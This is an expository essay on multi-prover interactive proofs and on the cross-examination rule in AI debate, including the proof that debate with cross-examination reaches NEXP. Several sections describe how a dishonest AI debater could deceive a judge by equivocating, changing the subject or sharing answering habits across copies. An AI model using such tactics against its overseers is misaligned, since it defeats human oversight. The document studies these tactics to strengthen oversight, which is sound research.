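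The provers' best plan is to memorise the same colouring, for example point 1 red, point 2 green, point 3 blue and point 4 red. They will always pass on heads. On tails they fail if the verifier picks the link between points 1 and 4, which are both red. This happens one time in six, so the verifier catches them with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 per round. Another colouring would do no better, since every colouring leaves at least one link between points of the same colour.

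Carol and Dave might try memorising different colourings. Suppose Carol's list has point 4 as red and Dave's has it as blue. On heads, the verifier asks them both about point 4 one time in four, and their answers conflict. They are therefore caught with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is worse for them than 1/12. Choosing at random between several plans doesn't help either, because the verifier catches each plan at least 1/12 of the time.

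Carol and Dave therefore survive a round with probability at most 11/12. They survive 40 rounds with probability at most (11/12)⁴⁰, or about 3%, and 100 rounds at most about once in 6,000 attempts. Talking between rounds wouldn't improve their chances, because the next questions would still be random. Babai, Fortnow and Lund make the same point about their own protocol in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*.

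A single prover who heard both questions could always pass the test. If the verifier asked about the same point twice, the prover would say red both times, and if the verifier asked about two different points, the prover would say red and green. This works for any set of points and links, so passing the test would be no evidence that a colouring exists.

The calculation for 40 rounds assumes that the verifier finishes each round before starting the next. If it sent all 40 questions at once, a prover could let its answer in one round depend on its questions in the others. Fortnow and colleagues assumed in an earlier version of their paper that this makes no difference, but later found a counterexample. In their counterexample, each prover receives a random bit and replies with a bit, and scores 1 if either of the two is 1. The provers win if their scores differ, which they can achieve at most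 half the time. If they played two simultaneous games independently, they would win both at most a quarter of the time. They can do better if each prover replies with two 0s when it received two 0s, and otherwise with two 1s. They then either win both games or lose both, and they win whenever exactly one of them received two 0s, which has probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

Simultaneous questions do work if there are enough of them. According to *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026), Raz first proved in 1998 that the chance of winning every game falls exponentially with the number of games.

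### Why a separated prover is like a written table

The colouring example treated each prover as a memorised list of four colours. Even a prover with unlimited computing power could do no better than such a list. Carol's answer can depend on her own question, the plan, and the random numbers she shares with Dave, but not on Dave's question. Once the plan and the random numbers are settled, she has exactly one answer to each question, so she could have written all four on a card before the round began without the verifier noticing a difference. More generally, Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) state in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* that in one-round games without quantum effects, the best strategy is always a pair of fixed functions from questions to answers, one for each player.

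A single prover who hears both questions has a larger table, with an entry for each of the 16 ordered pairs of points, so point 3 can be red in one entry and blue in another. Separating the provers removes this freedom. Carol's card has room for only one colour for point 3, so she is committed to that colour even though she has told the verifier nothing.

In a longer interview, Carol regains some freedom, because her later answers can depend on the questions she has already been asked. Fortnow and colleagues showed how to remove this freedom. They proved that multi-prover proofs can establish exactly the statements that a polynomial-time verifier could check by looking up entries in an untrusted table whose entries were all fixed before the checking began. Papers in this field call such a table an oracle. It differs from the oracle that stands for human judgment, because whoever filled in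 the table may be lying.

Two provers are enough to imitate the table. The verifier asks Carol all its questions, then picks one at random and asks Dave the same question. Dave hears only that question, so his possible answers form a table. If Carol's answers all match it, she has gained nothing from hearing the earlier questions. If she changes even one answer to suit what she has already heard, the verifier may catch her by asking Dave that question. With 100 questions, the chance of catching her may be only 1%, but if she needs to change an answer in every repetition, she will get through 500 repetitions less than 1% of the time.

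For this to work, Dave only has to be ignorant of what Carol has heard. He does not have to know more than she does or disagree with her.

### Solutions too long to read

Ben-Or and colleagues left open whether two provers could prove more than a single prover can. In 1990, Babai and colleagues showed that two provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Fortnow and colleagues had already shown that no number of provers can do this for problems outside NEXP. This is because a computer with exponential time can check a guessed table of the provers' answers by working out how the verifier would respond to them for every possible sequence of coin tosses.

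A single prover reaches only PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger, though this is unproved. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so two provers can establish some things that have no short written proof. This requires the verifier to use random coin flips. If the provers could predict its questions, they could write out the whole conversation beforehand as an ordinary short proof.

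The theorem is hard to prove because a very long solution may contain a single flaw. Suppose Carol and Dave claim they can line up 2ⁿ people so that everyone stands only next to friends. The verifier could ask who stands in two neighbouring places and check that they are friends. With n = 100, the line might have one bad pair among about 10³⁰, and a million random checks would have about a one in 10²⁴ chance of finding it. In the colouring example, by contrast, one link in six was flawed. Babai and colleagues say that replacing "for all" with "for most" clearly fails.

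The protocol therefore requires the provers to encode the solution so that any change to it affects almost the entire table. It first translates the problem into an exponentially long list of yes-or-no variables and a set of conditions, each involving three variables. A solution is a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each string of s bits. The encoding extends this list to a polynomial, a formula built from addition and multiplication, which also has values for inputs other than 0 and 1.

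With two-bit strings, the list has only four entries, say 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The formula x + y − 2xy gives exactly these values. If a prover changes the last entry to 1, the formula becomes x + y − xy, and the two lists differ in one place out of four. Now let x and y each take any whole value from 0 to 99. The formulas agree only where x or y is 0, so they differ at 9,801 of the 10,000 inputs, and one random check would detect the change 98% of the time. One random check is also likely to detect a change when there are 100 variables, as long as each can take enough values.

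The provers may not have used the code at all, so the verifier tests for that first. The code uses multilinear formulas, whose values lie on a straight line when only one variable changes. The verifier picks random lines along which only one variable changes, asks for the values at several points on each, and checks that those values change linearly. Babai and colleagues prove that a table of values likely to pass this test must agree almost everywhere with a multilinear formula.

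The verifier must then check that the solution satisfies every condition. It turns each condition into an expression that is 0 if the condition holds and positive if it fails, so all the conditions hold exactly when the expressions sum to 0. The sum has exponentially many terms, but a method called the sum check lets a prover establish its value by removing one variable at a time.

Suppose Carol claims that the entries in the four-entry list add up to 3, when they actually add up to 2. The verifier asks her for the subtotal for each x, which is the sum of the values at y = 0 and y = 1. The true subtotal is 1 for every x, but Carol can't give that answer because her subtotals for x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to 3. She might give the formula 1 + x instead. The verifier then picks x at random from 0 to 99, say 57, and Carol must defend a subtotal of 58 when the true one is 1. Her formula gives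 the true subtotal only at x = 0. The verifier repeats the step for y, which leaves a single value to look up in the table. The probability that Carol's false claim goes undetected is at most 2%.

In the debate about primes, a false total also led to a false part, but Bob had to point to it. A verifier choosing halves at random would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of following a single false count through 100 splits. In the sum check, the verifier can choose at random without such help, because nearly every choice leaves the liar with another false claim to defend.

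*Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Yang, 2013) sets out the complete protocol in five steps. Carol answers all the questions in the tests just described, and Dave answers only one, chosen at random from the questions about the table that Carol has already answered. Without Dave's answer, Carol could invent table entries as she went along, and the algebra would not protect the verifier. The algebra also requires the conditions to be written as an explicit formula, so the theorem can fail when they involve an oracle such as human judgment.

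The theorem limits only the verifier's work, but in practice the provers' work matters too. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-prover system for checking proofs that a logical formula has no solution. Such proofs can be exponentially longer than the formula. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a program that reads the whole proof. The provers did about 150 times as much work as an ordinary solver.

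### Keeping the provers apart

One bit of communication per round can be enough to ruin a test. In the colouring example, suppose Carol can use one bit to tell Dave whether her point is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. If it is 1 or 2, both use the colouring with point 1 red, point 2 green, and points 3 and 4 blue. The only bad link joins points 3 and 4, and the verifier cannot be testing that link because Carol's point is not on it. If her point is 3 or 4, they colour point 3 red, point 4 green, and points 1 and 2 blue, so the verifier never catches them in either case.

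If the provers can communicate freely, they are in effect a single prover, and the verifier can check only problems in PSPACE. But Asadi and colleagues proved that for any polynomial number of leaked bits, some two-prover protocol still works for every problem in NEXP, though its questions must be longer than the leak. One leaked bit lets Dave choose between two tables. If the test is strict enough that any single table nearly always fails, two tables will usually fail as well.

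Provers can also communicate through a careless verifier. If the verifier chose Dave's question in light of Carol's answer, she could use her answer to send him a signal. To prevent this, Yang proposes labeling every message with its origin and never sending a prover anything that depends on what the other has said. The protocol for NEXP can follow this rule because its questions depend only on the verifier's coin flips.

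A verifier that controls distance and timing can prevent two provers from communicating during a round. Czerner and colleagues say that a verifier cannot check whether provers are independent, and conclude that multi-prover protocols can offer safety but are unsuitable where security is needed. This is too pessimistic when the verifier has such control. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) placed two provers 60 metres apart, each beside its own verifier. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to cover that distance, and each round ended within 192, so neither prover could signal the other in time. The provers demonstrated that they had a three-colouring of a graph with 588 points and 1,097 links. Half a million rounds, which took about a second, reduced a cheating pair's chance of success to at most e⁻¹⁰⁰.

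The simple colouring test would have let the verifiers piece together the colouring from the answers. To prevent this, the provers in the experiment shuffled the colours before each round and split every point's colour into two random numbers. In each question, a verifier asked for only one of the two numbers. When the verifiers asked for different numbers at the two ends of a link, they could combine the answers and see that the colours differed, but the shuffling kept them from learning the colouring as a whole.

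Provers who are kept far apart can still share quantum entanglement. It cannot carry messages, but it can make their answers match better than any pair of tables could. Cleve and colleagues analyse a version of the colouring test with two colours and points arranged in a ring. With three points, provers without entanglement fail at least one time in six, while provers who share entangled particles can reduce this to about one in 15. The comparison with a written table therefore holds only for provers without entanglement, such as programs running on ordinary computers.

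Guan and colleagues propose another form of separation for AI models. The verifier saves a model's state, asks a question, then rewinds the model to that state and asks something else. The model has no trace of the first question, so its second answer cannot depend on it, and one model can play both Carol and Dave. They prove that this arrangement is as powerful as several provers, although converting a rewinding protocol into a two-prover one increases the chance of error. The separation fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that rewinding does not erase.

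### Allies with a common goal

The two provers, Carol and Dave, both want the verifier to accept, and neither gains by exposing the other. In AI debate, the judge relies on Bob to find the flaw in what Alice says, but here the verifier has to ask all the questions itself. Soundness holds even if both provers lie as well as possible.

Ben-Or and colleagues also mention a model closer to debate, which Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz were studying at the time. The verifier talks to two parties and can assume that one is honest, but does not know which. This is enough to decide every problem in PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues later found for debate. If NEXP is larger than PSPACE, a verifier can therefore decide more problems with two separated provers who may both lie than with one honest party and one liar.

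Babai and colleagues cite a result by Peterson and Reif, who described NEXP using a game with two allies and an opponent. The allies cannot communicate with each other, but the opponent communicates with both. The 1990 theorem shows that a polynomial-time verifier asking random questions can replace the opponent.

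## Cross-examination enters AI debate

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 had no cross-examination. A team at OpenAI added it in late 2019 because people playing the dishonest side in practice debates kept avoiding defeat by changing what their words meant. The rule's design resembles the questioning of separated provers, and the few published accounts of its origin point to complexity theory, although it shares its name with a courtroom procedure.

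### Law in the first debate papers

Irving and colleagues compared AI debate with the courts and suggested studying when legal argument leads to the truth and when it fails to. They did not mention lawyers questioning witnesses.

They also want AI debate to differ from human debating contests by letting debaters choose their own answers and by making one flaw enough to lose. In competitive debating, a team suffers for leaving any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. In AI debate, Bob has to expose only one bad argument, however many others Alice has made, because a short exchange could not otherwise settle a question with a huge tree of possible arguments. Judges may find this unnatural. If Alice makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Bob shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Jurors are free to treat a witness's testimony the same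 way, rejecting part of it and accepting the rest.

The 2018 paper already contained some of the ideas behind cross-examination, in passages unrelated to law. Its experiment with handwritten digits showed how much a liar gains from being able to change its story. Irving and colleagues also proposed letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. An opponent could then easily discover deliberate lies, though not necessarily refute them. They also discussed amplification, a related method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI to answer, and suggested training the question-asking AI to bring out inconsistencies in the answers.

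A year later, Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), called for experiments in which people would play the part of the AI debaters. They mention law as a field that might help and as expertise that a judge might lack. They add that lawyers, unlike most experts, may have been trained to construct coherent but misleading stories. They do not mention courts or cross-examination. They thank Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, for a conversation, but do not say what they took from it.

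Irving and Askell's view of lying conflicts with the legal one. They describe a game in which two players can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a judge who cannot. The judge could ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player would only need to look at the picture, while a human liar would struggle to invent details that fast. According to Sanchirico, courtroom questioning works because of this difficulty. Irving and Askell regard the request as a trick that ruins the experiment, because an AI liar might not have the same difficulty.

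A judge could ask questions in an informal debate among OpenAI staff about how fast quantum computers could solve a standard logic problem. In the previous debate, about theoretical computer science, a layperson had believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. This time the judge could interrupt at any time, and everyone who judged the debate, including people who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater.

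It had been hard to get specifics from the liar, though. When the honest debater asked for the exact matrix that the liar's supposed algorithm used, the liar offered a vague notion called "amplitude flow" and said the matrix was too big to write out. Irving and Askell warn against treating the transcript as data, but the same kind of evasion soon caused trouble in a longer series of debates.

### Debates between people at OpenAI

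Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), report on debates their team ran in the second half of 2019, with people in every role. Their motivating example is a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, so the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong ones. Rules that made honesty the better strategy for human experts might do the same for an AI that knows more than the people training it.

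Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to read the debate and decide within ten minutes, and to choose correctly more than 90% of the time. It set the target this high because honesty has a systematic advantage in the theory of debate, and a slight statistical edge would not have shown that honest human debaters have the same advantage.

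The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice melts into as much water as it displaced. The team looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. Some promising questions failed. Videos clearly showed how a slinky behaves, for example, but the debaters could not find a convincing explanation of why. With several other questions, the team tried to write a dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer.

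At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, read the exchanges and voted. The team planned to compare these votes with those of people who had seen no arguments, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers hurried through the task, so the team found better judges and let them talk to the debaters. Even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate, the results were unreliable.

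The theory assumes that Bob, the honest debater, can find the flaw in what Alice says and keep the debate on it. In practice, Alice could change the subject. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. A judge finds it hard to remember which questions are still unanswered, so a liar can evade them this way with little penalty.

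The dishonest debater could also break down the problem in a misleading way and fill in the breakdown with true claims. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking that breakdown seemed to do worse than one who presented their own case. Barnes and colleagues therefore wanted both debaters to move at the same time, and each to make a positive argument as well as attack the other's.

### Narrower debates and shifting meanings

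The team wrote new rules that forced each debate towards a single small claim.

1. Each debater writes an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Each then writes objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or disputes the objections to their own argument.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which.
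5. When no disputed objections remain, or the debaters reach a limit on rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Judges could assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so they could accept anything that both debaters agreed on and rule against a debater caught lying without weighing the rest of the case. The team later changed who chooses the subject of the next round. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, Barnes described a version in which either debater can choose but loses a small part of their score each time. An honest debater regains the lost points on reaching a real flaw, while a dishonest one who keeps attacking a sound argument finds no flaw and keeps losing points.

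Narrow rounds made evasion harder but equivocation easier. Suppose Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is ambiguous. On one reading it is true but does not imply Y, and on another it would imply Y but is false. Alice says she meant the first reading if Bob disputes X, and the second if he disputes the step from X to Y. A judge who looks mainly at the final round sees only one of these defences, and each is sound by itself. The judge cannot just penalise vague language, because no one can define every term in 250 characters, so the honest debater will be vague too.

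This happened in a debate about an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". Displacement is the volume of water that a floating object pushes aside. Suppose the iceberg weighs 100 kilograms and so displaces 100 litres, with 90 litres of ice and 10 litres of air below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the iceberg sinks until 100 litres of ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces 100 litres instead of 90, but the total, which included the air, is still 100 litres, so no water spills.

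Alice needs "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when Bob disputes that the displacement increases, but to include the air when he disputes that the water spills over. Bob can explain the switch to the judge in the few characters he has, but in Barnes and colleagues' experience this did not work reliably. They expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume.

### From a written list to a saved copy

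Barnes at first wanted debaters to commit to their claims in advance by writing down everything they might need to say. During the debate, they could then refer only to items on that list. This was unworkable because no one can write out an answer to every question an opponent might ask.

Barnes told Filan that she discussed this difficulty with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss suggested getting around it by putting the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. According to Barnes, who did not remember the details, Voss had once done a project on a similar mechanism for some complexity class. In their acknowledgements, Barnes and colleagues also credit a conversation with Voss for inspiring the idea.

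These two accounts are the best evidence of where debate cross-examination came from, and neither identifies the project. Multi-prover proofs are an obvious candidate. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which is also the class that two separated provers can reach. But other formal designs also resembled the new rule. Gutoski (2010) studied proofs with two competing teams of two provers, one team trying to make the verifier accept and the other trying to make it reject. The verifier questions all four provers. This looks much like a debate with an extra, separated witness on each side, but no published account connects it with Voss.

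The influence of the courts is harder to find. Barnes and colleagues explain "cross-examination" without mentioning trials, lawyers or witnesses, and Barnes did not explain the name in the interview. The name could have come from law, or from American policy debate, a student competition in which opponents cross-examine each other between speeches. The team knew about policy debate, since it was concerned that the attacking and defending sides there have unequal chances. Irving and colleagues compared AI debate to courts in general terms, but no source shows that courts influenced the design of the later cross-examination rule.

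### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets Bob question Alice as she was when she made a claim.

1. Alice writes the claim, and the system saves a copy of her at that moment.
2. Bob writes a question of up to 200 characters about what she meant.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. The judge does not see this exchange.
4. Bob may put the question to a fresh copy several more times, perhaps ten in all.
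5. He decides which part of Alice's argument to attack in light of the answers.
6. In place of an argument of his own, he may show the judge one question and its answer, for example if Alice now relies on a different meaning.

The judge therefore reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, whereas a jury must hear an entire courtroom cross-examination.

A saved copy has no information about what happened after Alice wrote the claim. It cannot tell whether Bob will attack X or the step from X to Y, so it cannot pick the meaning that suits her. Barnes explained to Filan that, under this rule, a debater's statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it. If all the copies give the same answer, Alice has committed to a meaning even though she didn't write it down, and Bob attacks whichever claim that meaning makes false. If the answers vary, he can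 show the judge a contradiction. If ten copies each chose between two meanings by tossing a coin, they would all agree only once in 512 attempts on average.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a debate about primes. Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob correctly says eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where Alice claims five primes and there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports her total by saying there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first figure is right. The second is also right if "between" includes 5, but then she has counted 5 twice.

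Without cross-examination, Alice could include 5 when Bob disputed the second figure and leave it out when he disputed the addition. So Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so Bob attacks the second figure. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked the addition.

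In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" counts both the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three possible results.

- The copies usually say that it means only the ice. Bob then attacks the step from the displacement to the spill. The ice may displace more water than before, but the tub overflows only if the total increases.
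- The copies usually say that it means the ice and the air. Bob then attacks the claim that this whole object sinks lower, because the air does not sink but escapes.
- The copies refuse to choose, or say that neither meaning is right. Bob rewords the question to meet their complaint. If they still avoid it, he shows the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion.

Barnes and colleagues expect Bob to win reliably in the first two cases, but they only hope he will in the third. They argue that Alice cannot win without making specific claims at some point. If a copy says a claim is badly framed and neither true nor false, Alice should not be able to rely on that claim later, because Bob can quote that reply. They concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

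One question was enough in both examples, but some concepts would take more text to define than a judge can read, so each answer leaves several other meanings open. Barnes and colleagues give an argument, which they call "hand-wavy", that cross-examination would help here too. Bob could ask about any detail, so Alice has to settle all of them at the start or risk contradicting herself.

They also assume that Bob can predict what the copies will say. The two debaters are the same model, so each is assumed to know everything the other knows. One reader of the post doubted this, arguing that two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not learn what the other had worked out. A reply suggested running both debaters on top of one shared network, as Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018, so that each could draw on the other's computations,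 but described this detail as uncertain. If Bob cannot predict the answers, he has to learn about Alice's position by asking, and he may not know what to ask.

The rule allowing repeated questions can also hurt honest debaters. Bob may ask a question ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes, and a dishonest debater may do the same to an honest one. If an honest debater's copies gave a careless or oddly worded answer 5% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one such answer about 40% of the time. A reader asked whether honest debaters would run into the same problems as liars, for instance when a symbol changes meaning partway through a calculation. The reader thought that showing the judge enough context would probably prevent this. The extra context would also take up some of the attention that the rule is supposed to save.

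### Substitutes for copying people

No one can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for debates between people.

The first is to replay part of the debate. If Alice's answer to a question about an earlier claim surprises Bob, they return to the round in which she made the claim. She confirms that she will give that answer, and they continue from there, with Bob free to attack something else. When a debate finishes without a replay, each debater must have predicted every answer that mattered. This produces commitment without separation, since Alice remembers the whole debate and only the rules stop her from reinterpreting the claim.

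The method depends on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep demanding replays and stop the debate from finishing. The debaters also have to tell each other enough about their thinking to avoid constant surprises. Barnes and colleagues accepted these conditions because they wanted to study incentives for AI systems, which developers can copy. People who cooperate with the rules can help show whether the incentives make sense, but not whether a determined liar could get around them.

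The second substitute uses teams of two and does keep people apart. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. As they argue, both can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, he can challenge it. Alice's partner then comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the point the question was about, and answers the same question. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. Bob's team wins the debate if the guess is correct.

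If Alice has changed her story, her answer should fit the later debate suspiciously well, and Bob's partner should be able to pick out the other answer. If she has not, the two answers should be hard to tell apart. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method and expected to find problems with it.

Readers found problems at once. Bob's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly without any evidence, so a team should always make a challenge if it thinks its chance of persuading the judge has dropped below 50%. The challenge also shows the entire debate to only one side's partner. The post did not explain what happens after a wrong guess or when the two answers differ only in wording.

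One reader suggested a simpler test in which Bob asks a yes-or-no question and wins if Alice and her partner give different answers. But he could ask something obscure and irrelevant, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, and two honest people might well disagree. A dishonest team could also agree beforehand to answer yes to everything. Another reader proposed reversing the question at random for one of the partners, so that a pair who always said yes would contradict themselves. Alternatively, Bob could word his question so that a yes helped his case.

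Human teammates can agree on answers beforehand. A saved copy of a model has no chance to talk to anyone, but training could give the model a habit of answering yes, or of choosing whichever meaning is usually safest, and every copy would share it. Separating the copies only keeps them from learning about the current debate. Another reader noted similarly that, in the human teams, Alice's partner might guess how the debate would go and match her answer without having seen it.

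Another objection is that the original question may itself be ambiguous. A reader gave the example of whether viruses are alive, where scientists understand the facts but disagree about what "alive" means. Questioning Alice's copies can show what she means by the word, but not what the person who asked the question meant. The reader suggested letting debates end in a tie when a question has no definite answer. But if the question is which of two actions is right, someone may still have to choose.

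### The evidence from the trials

Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and that it looked promising in several examples. They do not report how many debates used the rule, how often judges chose correctly with and without it, or whether any version reached the 90% target. Their evidence consists of worked cases, like the primes and the iceberg, that show how the rule can defeat a particular trick. In both cases, Bob already knows which phrase is ambiguous. Someone debating a less familiar subject would first have to notice the ambiguity.

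The trials with people also left the central part of the mechanism untested, because nobody could question a real earlier copy and the team had not tried the version with separated partners. At most, they tested replaying between people acting in good faith. The debaters and judges came mostly from inside the project, because the early rules still had failures that were easy to find. This was a sensible way to improve the rules quickly, but it gave little evidence of how often they would work for other people. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what the team had been doing.

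In August 2020, Barnes published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a post inviting outsiders to put the rules to a harder test by trying to beat them. The plan was to start with a small pilot, fix any problems with the set-up, and then bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The post also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters for at least two months.

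In the 2021 interview, Barnes said she and Christiano mostly did not expect developers to train AI systems through debate. They studied it because it was easier to try out with people than amplification, and they thought the two had the same basic limitations. She said Irving might be more inclined to use debate itself. Cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with. She thought changes to the rules had dealt with ambiguity, but not with arguments too long for either debater to check.

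## What has been proved about debate with cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues presented a theorem that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power, but they had little practical evidence for the technique. They linked to a separate proof, which one reader found hard to follow. The central argument is short and much simpler than the algebraic proof that two separated provers can reach the same class.

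### Catching a lie about an exponentially long solution

As in the two-prover proof, the first step is to translate the problem into an exponentially long list of variables, each 0 or 1, and a set of conditions that each involve three of them. A short program takes a condition's number and returns its three variables and the combinations of values they may take. Alice claims that some assignment of values satisfies every condition, and Bob denies it.

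1. Alice makes her claim, and the system saves a copy of her.
2. Bob names one condition that he says her solution breaks.
3. The verifier runs the program to find that condition's three variables.
4. It asks k fresh copies of Alice for the value of the first variable, k more for the second and k more for the third. Each copy hears the name of one variable and nothing else.
5. If any two copies disagree about a variable, Alice loses. Otherwise the verifier puts the three values into the condition, and Alice wins if they satisfy it.

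Even with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, the name of a variable is only 100 bits long, so the verifier has little to do.

If a solution exists, an honest Alice chooses one before the system saves her. Every copy answers from that solution, so she always wins.

Now suppose there is no solution. Whether a dishonest Alice answers from a fixed list or at random, each variable has a more common answer, which a fresh copy gives at least half the time. These more common answers form an assignment, so they must break at least one condition. Bob names that condition. Alice can win only if the copies agree on each variable and at least one variable gets its less common answer from all k copies. For any one variable, the chance that all k copies give the less common answer is at most 1/2ᵏ. The condition has three variables, so Alice wins with probability at most 3/2ᵏ. For k = 10, which takes 30 questions, this bound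 is 3 in 1,024, or about 0.3%. For k = 20, it is about three in a million.

A small puzzle has three variables, x, y and z, and eight conditions that each rule out one of the eight possible combinations, so it has no solution. Suppose Alice's copies always say that x is 0 and y is 1, and 60% of the time say that z is 1. Her most common answers are 0, 1 and 1, so Bob names the condition that rules out this combination. Alice avoids being caught only if all ten copies say that z is 0, which happens about once in 10,000 attempts.

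The protocol also works with the roles reversed. If the long solution proves a "no" answer, Bob claims to have one and Alice names the condition it breaks. Debate with this rule can therefore decide at least the problems in NEXP, and possibly more.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the extra power with a long computation. The halving argument for PSPACE works because the contents of the computer's memory are short enough to write down. When they are too long to write down, Alice can give the judge only a vague description of the midpoint. Exponentially many readings of that description may be consistent with the start of the computation, and exponentially many with the end, even if no reading is consistent with both, so Bob can't find the faulty half with a polynomial number of questions. Under cross-examination, Alice's copies in effect commit her to every bit of every memory state, so Bob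 can keep halving the computation until he reaches a single faulty step. If Alice then changes one of the bits involved, he asks copies of her saved at the beginning about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

### Independence and the opponent's knowledge

The proof uses the separation of the copies in two ways. First, no copy knows which condition Bob named. A single Alice who heard about all three variables could choose values that satisfy the condition, as a single prover could in the colouring test. Telling each copy the condition along with its variable would be just as bad, because all the copies could then follow the same rule for each condition and never disagree.

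Second, the copies make their random choices independently. If they shared a random number that Bob did not know, they could use it to pick one complete list of values out of many, and all answer from that list. Every list would break at least one condition, but possibly only one in 10³⁰, and Bob would have to guess which. Separated provers can share random numbers in this way, which is one reason their verifier needs the algebraic encoding.

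When Bob names the condition, he has to know Alice's more common answer for exponentially many variables and find a condition that those answers break. Barnes and colleagues assume he can predict her answers and, if they vary, how often she will give each one. Without this knowledge he could only name conditions at random, and a solution with one flaw would nearly always pass.

Bob's winning move therefore depends on how Alice lies. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her, but a Bob prepared for one set of lies may lose to another. Li and colleagues discuss a different protocol with the same weakness. They say that training for dominant strategies, which win whatever the opponent does, is much more stable in practice.

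Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge. A liar facing cross-examination wants to be unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of her, while agreeing with all her other copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates can't coordinate in secret, and they lose if they choose different moves. If one team settles on rock, the other team knows it and plays paper. If teammates pick at random, they choose different moves two times in three and lose.

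Computer scientists connected forgetful players with NEXP long before AI debate. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied games in which two opposed players try to convince a polynomial-time referee. They characterised NEXP using games whose players lack some information or forget what they once knew. A fresh copy of Alice is much like a player who forgets each question before hearing the next. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, notes that games in which both players see everything correspond to PSPACE under many different versions of the rules, but games in which they don't see everything correspond less reliably to any one class. A small change to the rules of cross-examination might therefore change what it can establish.

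### What happens when people supply the answers

Proof systems with two separated provers and debates with cross-examination can both decide any problem in NEXP, but only the debate result still holds when the conditions depend on human judgment.

Suppose one condition is that a reader would find clause c of a contract fair, where c is a string of 0s and 1s. The two-prover verifier has to extend every condition to a polynomial and ask about points where a digit might be 57. No reader has an opinion about a clause with such a number, and nobody has a formula for the reader's opinions that could be used to calculate one. The problem is clearest with a random oracle, whose answers come from coin tosses and so follow no pattern. The two-prover theorem and the single-prover theorem for PSPACE both fail with such an oracle.

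The debate proof uses only the ordinary values 0 and 1. Bob searches for a broken condition, and the verifier tests that condition with three of these values, asking the oracle an ordinary question if necessary. The bound of 3/2ᵏ doesn't depend on what the conditions are about, so the result relativises.

| Class | Provers needed if the problem is fully written out | Provers needed with any oracle |
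|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
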